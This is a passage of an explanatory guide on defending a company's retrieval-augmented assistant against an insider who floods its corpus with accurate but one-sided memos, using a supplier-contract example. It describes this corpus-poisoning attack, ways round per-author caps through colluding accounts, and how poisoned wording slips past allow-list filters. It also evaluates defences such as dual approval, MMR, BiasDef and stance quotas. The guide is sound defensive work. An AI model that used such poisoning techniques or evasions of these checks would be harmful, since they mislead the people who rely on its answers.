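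Counting origins corrects a different mistake, which is treating one person's repeated claim as independent evidence. Suppose the analyst uploads three memos that give A's late-order rate as 40%, while the delivery system and an independent customer survey both put it near 4%. A count of documents favors the false figure three to two, but a count of origins favors the lower figure two to one because all three memos rest on the analyst's word.

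The same count helps the manager weigh the one-sided memos. Three passages in the capped list favour B, but their facts come from only two sources, A's delivery records and B's own quotation. If the assistant printed "three passages, two original sources" beside its answer, the manager would know that the third passage adds nothing new, though not what evidence is missing. The count will be wrong if the "original source" field is wrong, and the analyst filled in that field in their own memos.

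### Colluding accounts, shared authors and new sources

A cap applies to each account separately, so anyone who controls a second account can get round it. In the last column of the table, the analyst uploads memos 1, 3 and 5 and a colleague uploads memos 2 and 4. The model then receives the same passages as it would without a cap, and three accounts could fill all five places. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that their defence relies on the identity provider to stop one person from holding several identities. A company can close unused accounts and link each contractor's accounts to one person, but it can't use the identity provider to detect two real employees who have agreed to help supplier B, or who simply share an opinion.

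Shared authorship causes the opposite problem, in which the cap removes honest documents. A connector may upload every delivery record under one service account, and the cap would then leave the assistant with only two of them. The cap can also exclude a specialist's work. If one engineer wrote the defect report, A's quality audit and the estimate of switching costs, the cap would admit only two of the three documents in A's favour, even though that engineer may be the only person in the company whose documents are useful for a question about quality.

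The operator could exempt automated feeds from the cap and apply it to people, and could tell the manager when the cap has hidden a third document by the same author. For a wiki page with dozens of editors, it makes more sense to count each passage against the person who wrote most of its current text, whom the version history can identify. If the page counted against everyone who had edited it, correcting a comma on a colleague's page could use up the analyst's own allowance.

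New sources lose the most from trust scores. In TriShieldRAG's formula, a document from an unknown source starts 0.225 below one from a trusted source, and relevance can add at most 0.20. If two documents are equally consistent, an irrelevant one from a trusted source would therefore outrank a perfectly relevant one from an unknown source. The inspector's first report would have this disadvantage when the company most needed an outside opinion on supplier B.

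Strict lists of approved documents have the same drawback. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested an assistant for building rules with a filter that admitted only documents whose hashes were on a list. The filter was the most effective layer in the study, but it couldn't distinguish a poisoned document from a genuine new one. It therefore excluded all new amendments, which users of building rules need most, until someone added them to the list.

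The filter also didn't exclude documents completely, because it never checked the short descriptions the assistant had written during indexing of the things and relationships each document mentioned. In 14 of 16 measurable cases, the wording of an excluded amendment still reached the model through these descriptions, and the wording of a poisoned document would too. At the example company, a false figure could also reach the model through meeting summaries and saved answers, so each of these needs a provenance record that lists the documents behind it. *VectorSmuggle* describes in-toto, a framework for software that does something similar by attaching a signed statement to every processing step.

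An operator could instead base trust on each source's record. Kumar and Sahaym describe a scheme in which every source starts neutral and gains or loses trust as reviewers confirm whether its documents were sound. When the system estimates the odds that a document is poisoned, a bad source history can multiply them by up to 20, and a good one can cut them to a quarter. This is fairer to the inspector, who would no longer start at a disadvantage. The scheme hasn't had a real test, because the source labels in the experiment matched the poisoned documents exactly, much as TriShieldRAG's did. It would also increase trust in the analyst, because reviewers would find the analyst's memos accurate every time.

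## Reviewing documents for independence and omissions

A reviewer who checks only for accuracy will approve the analyst's one-sided memo. To notice that the memo leaves out the defects in supplier B's trial batch, the reviewer has to see the defect report and have no reason to overlook it. Few companies can review 10,000 uploads a year that carefully, so the operator first has to choose which documents to review this way.

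### Sorting documents by the decisions they affect

The simplest way to choose documents for review is for the operator to first list the company decisions where a bad answer from the assistant would do the most harm, such as those about supplier contracts, safety procedures and large investments. Any document that could influence one of these decisions goes into a high-impact group, whatever its length or format. The group would include a two-line note about a defective part from supplier B but not a 60-page report on the staff canteen.

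The example company might sort its documents as follows. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What it could affect | Examples | Number a year | Review before the assistant can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | Standing instructions, trusted-site settings | 20 changes | Two administrators approve the change |
| A major decision | Memos about A or B, the purchasing handbook | 400 uploads | Someone without a stake approves the document |
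| Routine work | Project notes, training material, most correspondence | 9,600 uploads | None |

At 30 minutes per document, the cost depends almost entirely on how many uploads the company reviews:

all uploads: 10,000 × 0.5 hours = 5,000 hours a year

major decisions only (4%): 400 × 0.5 hours = 200 hours a year

Five thousand hours of review a year is about three full-time jobs. Two hundred hours is about four hours a week, or about 17 hours a year each if 12 people shared the work. Checking edits would take another 100 hours if employees changed high-impact documents 600 times a year and each change took ten minutes to check. Half an hour is enough to read a memo, check its main figures and look through related documents, but not to repeat the analyst's research.

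A document's author shouldn't have the final say over its group. Software can propose a group from the folder, the type of document and any supplier names in the text. The author can then move the document up to the high-impact group, but only someone else can move it down.

### An approver without a stake

In security, "separation of duties" means dividing a task among several people so that nobody can misuse it alone. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a strict version called dual authorization, in which two authorised people must approve an action before it goes ahead. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) recommend the same rule in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, drawing on about 3,000 insider incidents collected by Carnegie Mellon University.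 They reason that employees are less likely to do harm if they have to recruit a colleague first.

In one of their cases, an executive director could change important records without anyone verifying the changes. He wrote cheques to himself, entered regular suppliers as the payees in the accounting system, and altered the bank statements to match invoices he had forged. Comparing the invoices with the statements would not have exposed the fraud, because he had falsified both. For the same reason, an approver should take A's late-order rate from the delivery system, not from a spreadsheet the analyst attached to the memo.

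Gardner and colleagues warn that employees can easily get around a separation of duties that exists only as a policy. xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's instructions, but someone bypassed it. The assistant's software should therefore keep a high-impact document out of the index until a second person has approved it from their own account.

The head of purchasing is the obvious person to approve the analyst's memo, but may be a poor choice because a promise to cut costs this year, if the head has made one, would mean that B's lower price helps them too. A quality engineer or an accountant from another division would have less to gain. The company should check the register of interests and confirm that the approver doesn't work for the author and hasn't already recommended one of the suppliers.

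An approver can also lose their independence by changing jobs. Gardner and colleagues write that organisations often give employees new access without removing the old, and advise checking permissions at every change of role and at least once a year. When a quality engineer moves to purchasing, their right to approve supplier memos should end that day.

A second approver can't prevent fraud if both people are in on the scheme. In another case from the guide, a clerk at a department of motor vehicles and three accomplices issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over more than five years. One insider took the money in the car park and another processed the applicant indoors. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make such collusion harder. With 12 approvers, the company's software could assign one at random, so the analyst couldn't choose a friend. NIST also recommends that the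 staff who administer access rights not administer the audits.

### What the approver needs to see

When someone edits a document, the approver needs to see the old and new versions side by side. If someone changes A's late-order rate from 4% to 40% in a 30-page report, a person reading only the new version could easily miss the change. The assistant can keep using the last approved version until the approver decides.

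To review a new document, the approver needs to see the existing documents on the subject, which the assistant's own retriever can find. The software runs the question that the purchasing manager is likely to ask, once without the new memo and once with it, and displays the five passages retrieved each time. In the earlier illustration, this would bring up A's quality audit and the report on B's defects, even if the approver had never heard of either.

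This comparison can't reveal evidence that nobody has added to the corpus. If the defect report is still on an engineer's laptop, the approver will find out about it only by asking the quality team.

Every approval also needs an end date, because an accurate memo can become misleading even if its text doesn't change. B's price offer ends on 31 December, so someone should review the memo by then, or sooner if B delivers a second batch. A year is a reasonable default for documents with no natural end date. The company should set the same end date for all the documents about one decision. If A's quality audit expired in June and the memos for B stayed valid until December, the assistant would have the memos but not the audit for six months, even though nobody had tried to hide it.

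### Why a correct document needs further questions

Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, because companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would too.

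The standard checks for bias didn't explain the difference. The reviewers found no gap between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected which outcomes to report. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies (0.70 to 0.98). An approver can look for a similar mismatch in a memo by reading its figures before its recommendation.

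Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Sponsorship was not random, so part of the gap may exist because companies pay for trials they expect to succeed. Still, someone who checked only the methods would have had no reason to trust the sponsored studies less.

Sponsors can influence a study's research question, design, conduct, analysis, choice of results to report and wording of conclusions, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, told the site that no standard tool for assessing such studies counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias. An employee who writes a memo about two suppliers makes most of the same choices, and checking each figure for accuracy does not assess any of them.

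Wording alone can affect even experienced readers. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014) describes SPIIN, a randomised trial of "spin", or reporting that makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results show. The researchers selected published cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose abstracts ended with spin. They rewrote the abstracts without it, then randomly assigned 150 clinicians to read an original abstract and 150 to read a rewritten one.

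Those who read the spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 (0.07 to 1.35). The effect is modest and could be close to zero. But the participants were authors of trial reports, trial investigators and reviewers of French research grants, who should be hard to mislead about a trial. They also rated the trials with spin as 0.59 points less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed a weakness but still thought better of the treatment.

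Spin had a larger effect on patients and carers in a later set of experiments. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, gave 900 people news stories with or without spin and asked how likely the treatment was to help patients. For stories about preclinical research, the average answer was 7.5 out of 10 with spin and 5.8 without. For stories about early trials in people, the averages were 7.6 and 5.8. The texts and questions differed from those in SPIIN, so the larger gap doesn't prove that expertise protects a reader.

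There is much less evidence about decisions. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, found that only two of 35 reports had examined how spin affects readers, and only one of those had looked at decisions. That report compared articles about antidepressants for anxiety with the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of the same trials. Of 16 trials without positive results, three had articles containing spin, and the agency had judged all three questionable or negative. The agency's staff work from data that manufacturers submit, so they don't have to rely on the published wording. Three trials is a very small sample, but the result supports giving approvers the delivery records as well as the memo.

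These medical studies show that sound methods and accurate figures can accompany a slanted conclusion, and that people tend to be swayed by it. None of them tested a retrieval-augmented assistant, or a reviewer deciding whether to admit a document to one. It is still unknown how well an approver at a company would do with a checklist.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors deal with accurate but slanted text every day. According to Wikipedia's NPOV dispute page, most disputes about an article's neutrality arise because one editor assumes that factual claims make an article neutral. Editors also try to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, a principle they call due weight. A company can't copy this directly, because the most prominent view in its documents may be that of the employee who writes the most memos. An approver should instead weigh the defect report by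 the quality of the inspection behind it, even if it is the only document on the subject.

### A checklist for omissions

Researchers who look for spin compare the abstract with the full article. In *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, two trained researchers did this separately, using a standard form, and consulted a third if they couldn't agree. They gave a conclusion their highest rating for spin if it expressed no uncertainty and didn't recommend further trials.

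A company could use a shorter form. The table applies one to the memo favouring B, with illustrative answers.

| Question | Answer for the memo |
|---|---|
| Is every statement correct? | Yes. The delivery system shows that 4% of A's orders were late, and B's quotation confirms the price. |
| What does this decision usually depend on that the document leaves out? | Quality, the cost of switching and the terms of A's contract. |
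| Does it apply the same measures to both sides? | No. It covers a full year of A's deliveries and doesn't mention how B performed. |
| Does the conclusion go further than the evidence? | Yes. It recommends moving the whole contract and expresses no doubt, although B has delivered only one trial batch. |
| Who gains if readers accept it? | Supplier B, and the purchasing department if it has a savings target. The analyst has declared no interest. |
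| What would someone who disagreed add? | The quality team would add the defects in B's trial batch. |

An approver who asked only the first question would find nothing to comment on. The third question is there because writers can slant a report by choosing a convenient measure. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covered 93 reports of trials whose main result wasn't statistically significant. Thirteen of the abstracts emphasized a significant secondary result, and ten emphasized a significant result in a subgroup of patients.

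Asking who gains from the memo helps the approver decide where to look for missing evidence. If B gains, any missing evidence is probably about B's faults or A's strengths. The approver can ask this without guessing the author's motive.

The answers don't justify rejecting the memo, because the purchasing manager needs to know about the late deliveries and the price. The approver can ask the analyst to add a sentence about the defects. If the analyst refuses, the approver can admit the memo with a note that summarises the defect report and links to it. The software should attach this note to every passage it cuts from the memo, along with the provenance record. The operator should then ask the manager's question again to see whether the note changes the answer.

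### Misfiled documents and many small ones

The 200-hour estimate assumes that the company sorts its documents perfectly. Suppose the sorting software recognises 90% of the 400 high-impact documents and mistakenly flags 2% of the 9,600 routine ones. The approvers would then read 552 documents in 276 hours, and 40 high-impact documents would enter the corpus without review. If the analyst uploaded five memos and each had a 10% chance of being missed, there would be a 41% chance that at least one got through. The software could miss a memo even if nobody meant to deceive it, for example if the memo was called "Notes from Tuesday" and never named the suppliers.

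Checking routine documents at random is a slow way to find these mistakes. Checking a sample of 200 would take 100 hours and, on average, find fewer than one of the 40.

Even perfect sorting won't catch a slant that builds up across many minor documents. Suppose supplier A made 300 deliveries last year and 12 were late. Warehouse staff wrote a short note about each late delivery and none about the 288 that arrived on time. Every note is correct and too minor to review. If the manager asks whether A is reliable, the assistant could fill all five places with notes about late deliveries.

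To address both problems, the company can add a review shortly before each major decision. Someone with no stake in the decision asks the assistant the manager's question in several ways, collects the 20 highest-ranked passages and reads the documents that nobody has reviewed yet. At half an hour per document, this takes ten hours at most. The reviewer would find the misfiled memo because the retriever ignores which group a document is filed under. They would also see a dozen notes about late deliveries and could check with the warehouse, which would show that 12 out of 300 deliveries were late.

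### Delay, shared bias and honest advocacy

Employees may object that approval will slow the sharing of knowledge. Gardner and colleagues accept that detailed separation of duties can interfere with business and that small organisations may lack the staff for it. At the example company, 96% of uploads would reach the assistant without waiting, and 12 approvers could clear the rest, about eight a week, within two working days. Urgent documents need an exception. NIST tells organisations to consider the risks of dual authorization where safety depends on an immediate response. A warning about a dangerous part should therefore go into the corpus at once, labelled as unreviewed, and go through approval afterwards.

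If approval takes much longer than that, employees will start putting their findings in chat messages and meeting notes, which nobody reviews. The operator should track the waiting time and, if it grows, add approvers or shorten the list of major decisions.

Approvers may also share the author's bias, which is a harder objection to answer. Suppose two reviewers each miss an omission 40% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 16% of the time. But if both are purchasing staff who are tired of chasing A's deliveries, they may overlook the same evidence, and the figure could stay close to 40%. Choosing approvers from other departments helps, as does showing them the documents that the new one would displace. For the largest contracts, the company could ask a named person to make the case for the supplier that most staff want to drop. If everyone in the company would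 overlook the same evidence, internal review won't catch the omission, and the company will need an outside opinion.

A third worry is that review will penalize honest advocates. Slanted writing is common among people who have done nothing dishonest. Of the 93 cardiovascular reports, 45 had spin in the abstract's conclusion. Journals had published all of these reports, so expert review doesn't reliably remove spin. A company that treated slant as misconduct would discourage employees from reporting problems with a supplier.

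Wikipedia separates an author's interest from the value of the contribution. Under its conflict of interest guideline, anyone who edits for pay must disclose who is paying them and who the client is. The paid-contribution disclosure page extends this duty even to interns whose employer expects them to edit. Editors with a conflict of interest should avoid changing the affected article directly, but they can propose changes on its discussion page. An analyst who declares an interest in B could likewise submit a memo for someone else to approve.

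To protect sincere authors, the company should keep reviewers' comments about slant out of performance records and ask the same questions about memos favouring A as about memos favouring B. It also has to watch the approvers, because they can bias the assistant's answers by rejecting documents. The software should log each rejection with a reason, and authors should be able to appeal to someone outside both departments. If approvers rejected 30% of the memos favouring B and 5% of those favouring A, that person should read the rejected memos and decide whether the documents or the approvers account for the difference.

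## Balancing the evidence the assistant reads

Even a careful approver can't foresee every question, so an accurate but one-sided memo may enter the corpus and later displace the evidence against it from the documents the language model receives. The operator can still correct this when someone asks a question. After the retriever ranks the documents, software can choose a different five from that ranking to give the model, without judging anyone's honesty.

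### Picking passages that differ from one another

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method from 1998, favours passages that differ from those it has already picked. It starts with the passage most relevant to the question. It then scores every remaining passage d and adds the one with the highest score:

MMR score = λ × similarity(d, question) − (1 − λ) × similarity(d, closest passage already picked)

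The operator sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1, the formula reduces to ordinary ranking by relevance. At 0.5, it gives the penalty for resembling passages already selected the same weight as relevance to the question.

Suppose MMR has already picked the analyst's first memo, which covers supplier A's late deliveries. A second memo that nearly repeats it has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity to the first of 0.95, so it scores 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.95, or −0.05. The report on the defects in supplier B's trial batch has a relevance of 0.79 and a similarity of 0.65, so it scores 0.07 and MMR picks it instead. But if the second memo covers B's price, its similarity to the first might also be only 0.65. MMR would then score it 0.10 and pick it over the defect report, even though both memos favour B.

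Duan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG*, point out that similarity in wording doesn't reliably show whether passages support the same view. On three of four test collections, maximal marginal relevance (MMR) covered 7 to 16 percentage points fewer of the available views than the best possible selection from the same passages under the same length limit. For a survey question about corruption, MMR repeated three views and left out the respondents who saw no corruption.

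Wu and Saxena tested MMR against their one-sided passages, with λ at 0.5. The table gives their results for the negative direction.

| | No attack | 1 added | 5 added | 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant honest passages found, no defence | 64% | 54% | 6% | 1% |
| Relevant honest passages found, MMR | 34% | 22% | 26% | 34% |
| Shift in answers, no defence | – | 67% | 125% | 132% |
| Shift in answers, MMR | – | 89% | 87% | 85% |

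MMR works best against an attack that uses many similar passages, because it penalises repetition. Without an attack, however, it found only about half as many relevant honest passages as ordinary retrieval. When one passage was added, the answers shifted more with MMR than with no defence, and the same happened in the positive direction. This is probably because a single one-sided passage repeats nothing, so MMR keeps it while dropping some of the honest passages that would have offset it.

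Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding the Right Balance* that diversifying the passages helped when near-duplicates crowded the top of the ranking and the question needed several pieces of evidence, but made answers worse when the candidates contained few near-duplicates. Operators may be tempted to use MMR for every question because programmers can turn it on with one setting in the popular frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex.

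One question in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) needed an article on the 1925 Birthday Honours and another on George V. Ordinary retrieval returned five articles on different years' honours. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) returned one of those, followed by articles on Edward VII and a Marquess of Bath. Neither method returned the article on George V. The paper also reports that MMR consistently lowered ranking quality in single-field collections, which many company collections resemble.

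Brouillette and colleagues recommend diversifying only when the retrieved passages amount to fewer distinct documents than the question requires. Their software estimates the number of distinct documents from the embeddings. That estimate would catch five near-copies of one memo, but it would count five memos on different subjects as distinct even if they all favoured B.

### How BiasDef filters passages

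Wu and Saxena designed a filter called BiasDef that measures one-sidedness directly. It relies on the fact that the passages added in their attack tend to be both unusually relevant to the question and unusually one-sided. The filter works in five steps.

1. The retriever fetches more candidates than the model will receive, for example 20 for five places.
2. BiasDef calculates each candidate's polarization score, which is its position on the axis along which the candidates differ most.
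3. It tries relevance cut-offs from the highest to the lowest. Each one splits the candidates into a more relevant group and a less relevant group. BiasDef chooses the cut-off at which the two groups' polarization scores differ most, and treats the more relevant group as suspect.
4. It releases suspects whose scores resemble those of the other group, as long as this makes the two groups more different.
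5. It adds any other candidates whose embeddings lie close to the suspects, discards all the suspects, and passes on the most relevant candidates that remain.

To compare the groups in step 3, BiasDef divides the polarization axis into equal intervals and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

difference = Σ P(i) × ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

where P(i) is the share of the more relevant group in interval i, and Q(i) is the share of the less relevant group. With two intervals, suppose that 80% of the more relevant group leans towards B, compared with 20% of the other group. The difference is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln 0.25, or about 0.83. If both groups leaned the same way in equal proportions, it would be 0.

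In the earlier illustration, the analyst's five memos competed with eight honest documents. Suppose the cut-off falls just below the fourth memo, so the suspects are four memos and the timetable for the contract decision. Step 4 releases the timetable because it favours neither supplier, and step 5 catches the fifth memo because it resembles the other four. The model then receives the same five documents it would have received without the analyst's uploads: two for each supplier and the timetable.

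BiasDef kept more honest evidence under attack than any other method tested. With five added passages, it found 48% of the relevant honest passages, and the added passages filled 19% of the places. The answers shifted by 28% in the negative direction and 12% in the positive direction, compared with 87% and 118% for MMR. The filter added about half a second per question.

Wu and Saxena report that BiasDef reduced answer bias more than 6.2-fold relative to SMART, the best earlier method. The corresponding figure against no defence is 8.8. Both seem to be averages of six ratios, one for each combination of direction and number of added passages. In one of the six cases BiasDef left almost no shift, so that ratio is very large and raises the average. Dividing SMART's average shift by BiasDef's gives a factor of about four, which is still a substantial improvement.

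The researchers prove that the difference between the groups peaks at the correct cut-off if every added passage is more relevant than every honest one and also leans further to the same side. BiasDef was much worse at catching the quarter of the attack's passages that failed at least one of these conditions. With five passages added, about 20% of those that met both conditions got past the filter, compared with 60 to 67% of the others. A mildly slanted memo is therefore more likely to get through, though it would probably do less damage.

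Honest documents can also meet both conditions. If the quality team wrote three blunt reports about B's defects, BiasDef might discard all three. Even without an attack, BiasDef found 56% of the relevant honest passages, while ordinary retrieval found 64%. The risk may be greater at the example company, where so few documents discuss the contract that one or two could move the cut-off.

### Two for, two against and one neutral

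Yang and colleagues balance the documents the assistant reads instead of trying to identify suspicious ones. A small language model, which can run on the company's own computers, labels the 20 highest-ranked candidates as for the proposal, against it or neutral. Their software then selects the two highest-ranked documents on each side and one neutral document. If the top 20 contain too few of one kind, it searches down to rank 50. If it still can't fill all five places, it uses the highest-ranked documents left, whichever side they take.

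The software also adds a warning to the prompt that the documents may be unbalanced and that a long or forceful one shouldn't decide the answer, along with an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

If the purchasing manager asked whether to move to supplier B, the model would receive the analyst's first two memos, but also the report on B's defects, A's quality audit and the timetable. A per-author cap of one would replace the second memo with A's delivery record.

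The table shows how much closer the whole defence moved the stance score to zero, where supporting and opposing answers cancel out.

| Poisoning share | Reduction when added documents support the proposal | Reduction when they oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 0.106 | 0.111 |
| 11.9% | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| 14.4% | 0.293 | 0.203 |
| 18.9% | 0.350 | 0.313 |

The evidence is weaker at the lowest share, where there was less bias to remove and both confidence intervals included zero. After adjustment for eight tests, both p-values at that share were 0.176, so chance could plausibly explain the reductions. At the three higher shares, the adjusted p-values were 0.009 or less.

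Most of the improvement came from balancing the documents, because an instruction to weigh both sides can't do much when all the documents in the prompt support one side. At the two highest shares, balancing alone moved the score 0.186 to 0.287 closer to zero, while the instruction alone moved it 0.019 to 0.130 closer. With both measures, the score ended within 0.034 of zero.

Yang and colleagues also compared balancing with MMR at the highest share, without the extra instruction. When the added documents opposed the proposal, MMR gave the model slightly fewer of them per question (0.90) than balancing did (0.99). But the score was −0.148 with MMR and +0.038 with balancing. Giving the model evidence from the other side seems to have mattered more than keeping out a few more of the added documents. When the added documents supported the proposal, the two methods' scores weren't clearly different.

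Balancing didn't seem to make ordinary answers worse. With no added documents, a judge model gave answers 4.5 out of 5 for coverage of the relevant arguments when balancing was used and 4.0 when it wasn't. Its ratings for accuracy and support from sources hardly changed. Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also gave the ones produced with balancing higher marks for coverage.

The defence depends on correct labels. The classifier identified the correct side for about 90% of the added documents, but the chance of at least one error grows over five selections. At least one selected document was mislabelled for 64 of the 210 questions when the added documents supported the proposal, and for 49 when they opposed it. With the full defence, the answers to those questions weren't clearly more biased than the rest, though the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

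One of these errors could easily occur with supplier memos. For a question about electronic voting machines, two documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier mistook their negative tone for opposition to the machines, so the software gave them the two places meant for opponents. The model therefore received four documents supporting the machines and none opposing them. The analyst's memo supports B largely by criticising A, so it might be mislabelled in the same way. An operator should test the classifier on memos like this before relying on a quota.

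Running the classifier takes little time. Labelling 20 documents took 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor and 0.95 seconds on an ordinary processor, about 1.5% and 16% of the time the main model took to write an answer. Labelling 50 took 0.34 and 3.8 seconds. Preparing the training examples would probably be more work for a company, because the researchers used 1,898 documents with known positions, plus a paraphrase of each.

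### When one side has better evidence

Yang and colleagues tested questions that have no widely accepted answer, so giving each side equal places is reasonable. Suppose instead that the company has 20 honest reports about supplier B, of which 18 advise against using it and two favour it. The quota selects both favourable reports and two of the unfavourable ones. No report is neutral, so the fifth place goes to the next report in the ranking, which is probably another against B. Reports favouring B then make up 40% of what the model receives but only 10% of the company's reports.

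Media researchers call this false balance. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines it as giving equal time and weight to unequal arguments, and notes that it favours the minority view. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), it often begins with a sincere wish to be fair, which interest groups can exploit to spread doubt. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of how people judge AI answers, reports that their objections include both one-sidedness and false balance.

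A quota can even help an insider. Suppose the 18 reports against B are the only honest ones, and the analyst wrote the other two. Under ordinary ranking, those two would have to compete with all 18 for a place in the top five, but the quota reserves two places for them.

Ordinary ranking can also mislead the manager. If a report's rank were unrelated to the side it took, the top five would contain no report favouring B about 55% of the time. In those cases, the manager would get the right overall impression but wouldn't learn that anyone disagreed, or why.

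Another option is to assign places in proportion to the number of reports on each side. With 18 reports against B and two for it, reports against B would get at least four of the five places. But an insider could then gain places by uploading more memos, a problem the quota solves. The 18 reports could also all repeat the findings of one inspection.

Keeping both sides in the prompt and adding the totals may be better. For example, the assistant could state that 18 of the 20 reports it found advise against B, that they draw on six original sources, and that one analyst wrote both reports in favour. The software should take these figures from the stance labels and provenance records, and show them to both the manager and the model. The company would have to test whether the totals stop the model from treating the two sides as equally strong, because the experiments described here didn't examine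 this.

The quota should also be turned off for questions of fact. If someone asks what share of A's orders arrived late, the assistant has no reason to save two places for documents that give the false figure of 40%.

### Missing evidence and a choice among five suppliers

A quota can select only from the documents the retriever finds. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the software couldn't fill the quota in 10 of 420 cases, each time because it found no neutral document. On a question about selling birth control without a prescription, the top 20 results contained 11 documents in favour and nine against, and searching down to rank 50 found nothing neutral. The model therefore received three documents in favour and two against. All five were genuine and correctly labelled, and the answer still favoured the proposal.

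Shortages would probably be more common at a company, because few people write about its suppliers. If nobody had uploaded the defect report or any other evidence favouring A, the software would search all 50 documents, find none, and fill the empty places with more memos favouring B. An operator could change this rule so that the places stay empty and the assistant tells the manager it found no evidence for A.

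The categories "for" and "against" also work badly when the company is choosing among five suppliers. If the question is whether to leave A, documents favouring B, C, D and E all count as "for" and share two places, so at least two of the four alternatives will be missing unless one document covers several suppliers. If the question is whether to choose B, a document that favours C counts as "against", even if it contains no criticism of B.

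BiasDef has a similar limitation because it places every document on one line. With five suppliers, documents favouring B might lie at one end and those favouring E at the other. A document that strongly favoured C could then fall in the middle and look neutral.

Duan and colleagues use a measure that allows for more than two positions:

viewpoint coverage = views that at least one selected passage supports / all the views available

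If the selected passages supported three of the five suppliers, coverage would be 60%. The researchers trained a small program to predict which passage would add a view the selection lacked. On one set of survey data, the program covered every view, but that test had only six questions. On another set, with 34 questions, it covered 89% of the views and MMR covered 84%, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The researchers didn't test whether the language model's answers improved.

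Retrieving one passage per supplier would still be a low standard for this decision, because the model might receive C's strengths and E's weaknesses and have no common basis for comparing them. Including one favourable and one unfavourable passage for each supplier would take ten places instead of five.

### Choosing between a quota, a comparison and a warning

The software could make the assistant compare every option on the same criteria instead of asking one broad question. For the supplier contract, these might be price, delivery, quality and the cost of switching. The software would run a separate search for each supplier on each criterion, or eight searches for two suppliers and 20 for five. It would then put the evidence in a grid and mark any blanks.

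In the illustration, the search for B's quality would find the defect report even if the analyst's memos outranked it on the original question. The grid would also show a year of delivery figures for A and almost none for B. Someone other than the analyst should choose the criteria, because leaving out quality would bias the comparison. The analyst's memo might still be the only evidence for some entries, so each entry should list the author and source of its evidence.

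Adding a warning to the answer takes less work. One way is to prompt the model, as in *ConflictScore* (2026), to word its answer cautiously, attribute claims to particular documents and acknowledge any conflicting views in them. But the model can't acknowledge a view that none of the five passages contains. The software could instead count the stance labels and print the result, for example that four of the five passages favour B.

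Such a count can result from either manipulation or honest agreement. If 18 of 20 reports are against B, a random selection of five will include at least four against it about 95% of the time. The warning should therefore give the numbers without calling the evidence biased. If it appears beside most answers, the manager may stop reading it.

The table compares the three approaches in the supplier illustration.

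| Situation | Fixed quota | Required comparison | Stated warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memos for B crowd out the evidence for A | Restores some of that evidence if the labels are right | Finds the defect report by searching for B's quality | Gives the count, but the manager has to look for the missing evidence |
| 18 of 20 honest reports advise against B | Overstates the case for B | Shows the evidence on each criterion, but may still need the totals | Gives the split if the software counts all 20 |
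| The corpus contains no evidence for A | Gives the empty places to memos for B, unless the operator changes the rule | Leaves visible blanks | States that no passage supports A |
| The company must choose among five suppliers | Leaves some suppliers out | Covers all five in 20 searches | Names any supplier that no passage mentions |

Only the quota, of the three, has been tested directly against accurate one-sided documents and shown to help, and only on public controversies. The comparison still seems better for the supplier contract because it can handle unequal evidence and more than two options. The extra searches are manageable if the company requires a comparison only for major decisions. For other contested questions, the company could use the quota with the totals added, as long as the classifier works on the company's own documents. It could print the count in both cases, since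 the software would already have most of the information.

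## Detecting a shifted recommendation and removing its source

Some one-sided answers will still reach the purchasing manager, because a classifier can mislabel a memo and a quota can't select evidence that nobody has uploaded. The operator can look for these answers by asking the assistant a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and checking whether its recommendations change. When a recommendation changes, the operator has to find out which documents caused it and whether anything is wrong with them.

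### Asking the same questions after every update

The example company could choose 60 questions about its major decisions. About 40 documents arrive each working day, so it makes sense to ask the assistant these questions once a night, after the index includes the day's changes. The operator should store the answers outside the corpus so the assistant can't retrieve them as evidence.

The log needs more than the recommendation. This illustrative one covers the supplier contract.

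| Recorded | Before the analyst's five memos | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | B in 10 of 20 answers | B in 16 of 20 answers |
| Passages retrieved | Timetable, A's delivery record, defects in B's trial batch, B's price quotation, audit of A's quality | Four memos and the timetable |
| Authors cited | Five people | The analyst for four passages, a colleague for one |
| Options left out | None | Extending A's contract for six months, splitting the order between A and B |

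Someone has to list the realistic options beforehand to fill in the last row. The last two rows matter most if the assistant already favoured B, because its recommendation would then stay the same when the memos arrived, but the log would still show the analyst replacing four other authors.

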